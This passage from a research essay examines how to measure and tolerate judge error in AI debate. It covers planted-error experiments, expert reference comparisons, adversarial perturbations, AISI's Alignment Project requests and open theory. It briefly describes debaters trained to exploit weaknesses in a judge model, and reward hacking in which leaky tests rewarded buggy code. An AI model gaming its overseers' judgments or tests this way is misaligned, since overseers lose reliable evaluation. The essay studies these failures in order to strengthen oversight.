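Experimenters cannot set a person's error rate directly, but a program can change a known share of the person's leaf answers before the debate continues. This controls the rate exactly but doesn't reproduce how a mistaken belief affects the rest of someone's reasoning. Experimenters could instead give judges a reference sheet with a known share of wrong entries, as long as they tell the judges about the errors afterwards. They could also choose questions that earlier participants misjudged at known rates.

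Experimenters could make planted errors realistic by copying mistakes that judges have made in past debates. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong debate verdicts, the judge had changed sides and then immediately ended the debate. Experimenters could have an AI judge end the debate when its preferred answer changes, and vary how often it does so.

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models, and even the larger number is small for a long series of training runs. An AI judge that makes the same mistakes as people would solve this problem. The project behind the detective-story study is trying to build one. Its web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, gave September 2026 as the target date for a dataset, an analysis and a model of how people decide. In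 October, Liu and colleagues released the 68 debates, the participants' anonymised responses and the analysis code. Their statistical model estimates the average effect of a manipulative style but cannot predict which debates will mislead which people.

A better model would still fail to reproduce errors that nobody made during data collection, and it would have weaknesses of its own. Suppose it agrees with people on 95% of ordinary debates. Debaters trained against it might make almost every debate one where it disagrees with people, and the experiment would measure mistakes that people do not make. The experimenters should therefore show people a sample of the final debates at each error rate. If people and the model agree much less often than they did before the debaters were trained, the curve describes the model rather than people, and the researchers have to add people's new verdicts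 to its training data and start again. Carro and colleagues also found that debates that helped people often failed to help AI judges, which is another reason for caution.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Planted errors require questions with known answers. On other questions, the experimenters would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of a more expensive reference, such as a team of experts who spend several days on each question.

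The experts' reference answers will also contain mistakes, which limits how precisely a comparison can measure the judge's error rate, ε. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the experts on 2%. They will disagree on 7% if they never make the same mistake, and on 3% if the judge also makes all of the experts' mistakes. In general, ε differs from the rate of disagreement by at most the experts' error rate. If the disagreement is 3% and the experts are wrong on at most 2%, then ε is between 1% and 5%. That range may be good enough if failure is gradual with a slope near 1. If failure is abrupt at a critical error rate of 3%, the range doesn't show whether the judge is above or below it.

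The experts should look at questions that trained debaters raise. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for automatic checkers come from fixed sets of answers. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers it was first given but only 17% of those from a stronger model. In a debate experiment, a program could record every leaf question, and the experts could review a random sample at several stages of training. Repeated samples would show how fast the judge gets worse, which may have mattered more in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* than how good the judge was at the start.

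If experts agree with the judge on all of 300 randomly chosen leaf questions, and the experts are right, the judge's error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. In the brittle ten-round example, the honest debater stayed safe only if the judge erred on at most one leaf in 20,000. Checking that would take about 60,000 questions and experts who are almost never wrong. If debate is brittle, it may be impossible to verify that any human judge is good enough.

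Samples should also record the kind of question, because an average error rate in debate could hide errors concentrated in certain kinds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar concentration in models trained on programming tasks with incomplete tests. Close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand. The weak tests had still seemed harmless, because the gap on separate tasks stayed within a margin that the researchers had set in advance.

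### Experiments that the Alignment Project has asked for

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another research agenda of the Alignment Project, calls for several experiments of this kind with people. One would test how oversight protocols respond to small perturbations, since researchers may be unable to prove that their algorithms are stable. For example, experimenters could change some of the answers to sub-questions and see whether people reach a different conclusion. If each answer has at most a 5% chance of being changed and the conclusion changes 15% of the time, the argument magnifies errors by a factor, ρ, of at least 3.

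Testing only random changes would make arguments look more stable than they are. In the vote where 66 of 99 studies favour a drug, changing each answer independently with a probability of 5% would almost never reverse the majority. An opponent who chooses which answers to change can reverse it with only 17. The experiment should therefore also include changes chosen by an opponent to do as much damage as possible.

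AISI also asks researchers to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. Michael and colleagues did not include it in their debates. It is difficult to do with human debaters, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. Instead, two teammates could prepare a case together, and one could then answer questions about it without hearing the rest of the debate. They might still understand the case differently, so a contradiction between them wouldn't prove dishonesty. Experiments with AI debaters would avoid this problem and could use people only as judges.

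The agenda also asks for a human trial of prover-estimator debate. The estimator has to give a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims, which means eight numbers for three sub-claims and 1,024 for ten, so a trial with human estimators would have to use steps with very few sub-claims. It could still test whether honest arguments win when neither side can find the flaw in a false argument. The reinforcement-learning agenda asks for a version with language models on existing question sets. Guan and Hou's experiment with small models partly does this, though their prover learned too little to settle much.

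Some other requests have been partly met. In small jury experiments, Carro and colleagues tested whether it helps to pool several people's judgments, weight them by confidence or let raters talk, all of which are questions from the agenda on cognitive science. The human trial of prover-estimator debate and the replication of cross-examination still seem to lack published results.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the institute's first grants, chosen from over 800 applications, and put the total funding at £27 million. The announcement describes three projects, none of which is a human trial of debate. The closest is LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Some of the other 57 projects may address the requests more directly. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund is not taking applications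 and is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Theory that would make the results more useful

Irving notes that Anthropic's research agenda, like the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. His rejection rule, which lets Bob overrule the judge on a limited set of questions, still lacks a guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. A useful theorem would show that Bob can name the judge's errors in advance with not much more computation than Alice needs to find and exploit them.

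Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, which gives some hope because Bob can then search for weaknesses in the same way as Alice. The remaining difficulty is unrelated errors that no short rule covers, and the planted-error experiment could show how much they matter. A theorem about errors with short descriptions may be enough if trained debaters exploit only errors with a visible feature, but it won't be enough if they also learn to exploit a list of unrelated errors.

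Researchers also need a guarantee for errors that are neither independent nor in the worst possible places. For such errors, the tolerable error rate in the ten-round tree with two sound replies to each challenge would lie between 0.1% and 38%. A theorem could narrow this range by accounting for how often the judge rejects both replies, which researchers can easily measure by asking the judge about both. A judge that rejects each sound reply 10% of the time would reject both in 1% of cases if its errors were independent and in 10% if they were fully shared. A few hundred pairs of replies would be enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

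Lechner and colleagues' result does not establish how many wrong answers each wrong verdict in training causes in practice. An experimenter can plant a known number of wrong verdicts and count the extra wrong answers that follow. A developer could tolerate much more judge error if each wrong verdict caused two extra wrong answers than if it caused 20.
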